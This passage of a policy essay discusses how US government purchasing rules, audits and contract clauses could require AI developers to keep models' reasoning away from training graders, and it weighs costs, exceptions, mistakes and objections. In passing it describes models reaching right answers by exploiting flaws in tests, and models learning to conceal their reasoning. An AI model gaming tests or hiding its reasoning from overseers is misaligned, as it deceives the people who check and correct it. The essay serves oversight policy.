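Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Regular legal audits are a better basis than a list, because the developer would already be dealing with an outside auditor. If the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own published safety policy, the developer could write the grading rule into that policy, and an agency could ask for the relevant part of the report. An annual audit could still come too late for a model trained and sold between two visits, so it would work better if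 the auditor could collect evidence during training and report before the sale.

The White House accord of September 2026 includes outside auditors and would not have to wait until 2028, but the Associated Press reported that it is voluntary. How useful its audits would be for this purpose depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may inspect and whether agencies can see the result. A purchasing contract could make some of this binding. A company that has publicly agreed to outside auditors would find it awkward to refuse a customer's request for one specific check.

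For now, the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has accepted, and that OpenAI has promised to match, may be best placed to check a training practice, since they would be inside the company during training. Buyers would need to know that these evaluators could publish an unfavourable finding without losing access. GSA's clause provides a practical precedent for using outside reports. According to Legal 500, contractors can rely on existing audits and certificates to show that subcontractors handle data properly. An agency could accept a training certificate in the same way, instead of inspecting each developer itself.

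### Costs, exceptions and mistakes

A developer that already keeps reasoning away from its graders would mainly have to pay for the audit. If the audit cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), the developer in the earlier example would agree to the requirement, because it made $50 million in profit from government contracts.

A developer whose graders do read the reasoning would lose more by complying. Graders can see from the reasoning that a model reached the right answer by exploiting a flaw in the test. Without it, the developer might have to build better tests or accept a less reliable model. On the figures in that example, the developer would give up the government's business if the change cost it more than about 0.11 percent of its private sales. So the rule would probably keep developers that already follow the practice from dropping it, but do much less to get others to adopt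 it.

Purchasing terms that only keep developers from dropping a training practice would still be useful if competition is pushing them to drop it. A company that had promised the practice to hundreds of agencies would have to tell them before stopping.

The rule would need exceptions, including one for models that nobody sells, because researchers may want to train a model with a grader that sees its reasoning to learn how concealment develops. OMB already exempts national security systems from its bias rules and does not require agencies to apply them to models they obtain under free, open-source licences. If a training requirement copied both exemptions, it would not cover some of the government's most sensitive uses, and developers could keep a non-compliant product for those customers.

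Mistakes are harder to handle than exceptions. A programming error might expose a model's reasoning to a grader for a week, and the developer might not find out until the model is on sale, when it can't undo the training. If the penalty is losing every federal contract, employees have a strong reason not to look for errors. A more sensible rule would require prompt notice, with an estimate of how much training the error affected, and let agencies decide whether to keep the model. GSA already gives contractors 72 hours to report a material violation of its clause once they know about it.

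Agency heads should have to publish the exceptions they grant so that outsiders can count them, which was difficult under the Energy Star rule.

### Adding other buyers

The federal government would have more influence if other customers asked for the same thing. GSA's agreement with Anthropic already pools buyers on a small scale, because it is open to state, local and tribal governments as well as federal agencies. The company estimates that its 40 percent discount could save the government $1 billion. Saving that much would require purchases worth $2.5 billion at full price, or $1.5 billion after the discount. If governments spent that $1.5 billion in one year, it would be nearly 2 percent of Anthropic's October run rate, far more than they seem to have spent so far. But the $1 billion is a seller's estimate of a possible saving, and the agreement has no minimum spending commitment.

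Large companies matter more, since Anthropic's 250 or so biggest customers provide at least 7 percent of its revenue. Each company could cite the same published definition in its own contract, so they would not have to negotiate as a group, which might raise problems under competition law.

Allied governments could cite the definition too, though American rules make this slightly awkward. GSA's clause requires contractors to disclose whether they have modified a model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. The clause doesn't ban such changes, but a developer might hesitate to tell a suspicious American official that it had changed its training to satisfy the EU or the UK. A definition maintained by an independent body would avoid some of that suspicion. It would also be harder for one administration to withdraw, whereas GSA can rescind its clause and OMB's memo will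 lapse in December 2027 unless renewed.

### Proposals and objections

Most proposals to use purchasing for AI safety have been less specific than this example. *Frontier AI Auditing*, for instance, calls for independent audits before sensitive purchases. A Senate bill concerns incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA. Incident reports are easier to require than a training practice because the customer may see the incident itself, but they arrive after something has gone wrong.

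One objection is that developers would satisfy a training requirement with paperwork. OMB's response to the "unbiased" order supports this objection, since most of what agencies must request already existed. The standard contract clause for efficient products had the same weakness. The objection is weaker against a rule that requires an auditor to examine what graders received, but it would apply fully if agencies accepted a paragraph in a summary document instead.

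Stricter terms could also reduce the number of bidders. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, warned that parts of GSA's June draft would be unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and asked for a phased timetable. After the final version, the Alliance for Digital Innovation said some terms could still keep technology companies out of the government market. Both groups represent sellers, so they can be expected to argue for lighter terms, but there are so few frontier developers that losing even one bidder would be serious. An agency could reduce the risk by favouring certified models when it scores bids, and requiring the certificate only after several developers have one.

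The most difficult objection is that the government can use purchasing to demand whatever it currently wants. Within eight months, the same administration used purchasing to demand politically neutral models and to punish a company that would not remove its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a letter, Senator Markey called the "unbiased" order unconstitutional and urged AI companies to fight it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that an administration with a political agenda could interpret even GSA's softened wording broadly.

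People who want safer AI may dislike the next purchasing condition, and a developer that gets used to changing its training for the government will find it harder to refuse a bad request. A narrow technical rule limits this danger somewhat, because an auditor can check whether a grader received a model's reasoning. It is harder to settle what counts as "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that is still in GSA's clause.
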